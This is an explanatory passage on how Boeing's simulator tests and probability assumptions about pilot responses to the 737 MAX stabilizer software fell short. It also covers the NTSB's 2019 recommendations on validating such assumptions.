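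Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. Its engineers made the tail move as the software would have moved it, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not face the confusing warnings that the same fault set off in real flights. In those flights, the captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and altitude.

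Three crews faced this combination, and each responded differently. On the flight before the first crash, in the same aircraft, the crew countered several movements before the captain switched off the electric motor that moved the tail. When the captain switched it back on, the problem returned, so the crew switched it off for the rest of the flight and landed safely. In the first crash, the crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. In the second crash, the captain began to correct the first movement about three seconds after it ended, and the crew soon switched off the motor. The aircraft's nose still tended to drop, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. Flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on about half a minute before impact, and the software moved the tail again.

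Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise a continuous movement as a runaway tail and follow the procedure for one. In the accidents, the software moved the tail for about ten seconds and, if the pilots corrected it, waited five seconds and moved it again. A pilot could react quickly to each movement without recognising the pattern, so a model that predicted only the time to the first response would have missed the problem. A model that used an average would also miss problems where safety depends on the worst responses, as it does when drivers take over from automated cars.

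Suppose that Boeing had put the chance of a crew failing to control the aircraft at one in 1,000. If that were correct, the chance that at least two of three crews would fail is about three in a million. The three flights therefore make such a low estimate very hard to believe, although they cannot show what the true probability was. Investigators knew of these flights because of the crashes, and other crews might have dealt with similar faults that investigators never heard about. The error would also have greatly changed the estimated risk. If a faulty sensor activated the software once in a million flights, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would lead to one crash in a billion flights, while a failure rate of one in two would lead to 500 crashes in the same number of flights.

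In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations concerning assumptions about pilots. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider how every alert that a failure might produce would affect pilots' recognition and response, on the 737 MAX and most other passenger aircraft. It also asked the FAA to develop "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about pilots, and then to revise its rules to use them (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Finally, it wanted better diagnostic aids to show pilots which of several alerts mattered most.

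Adding the missing alerts would make a simulator test much more realistic, but a test with few crews still could not show that failures are rare. If 14 crews all handled the failure correctly, the method used at Halden would still allow a failure probability as high as 0.13. The NTSB also recommended that Boeing change the design, procedures or training where necessary to limit the harm when pilots do not respond as it assumed. For example, an engineer can limit how far the software can move the tail without knowing whether one crew in ten or one in 1,000 would respond differently.
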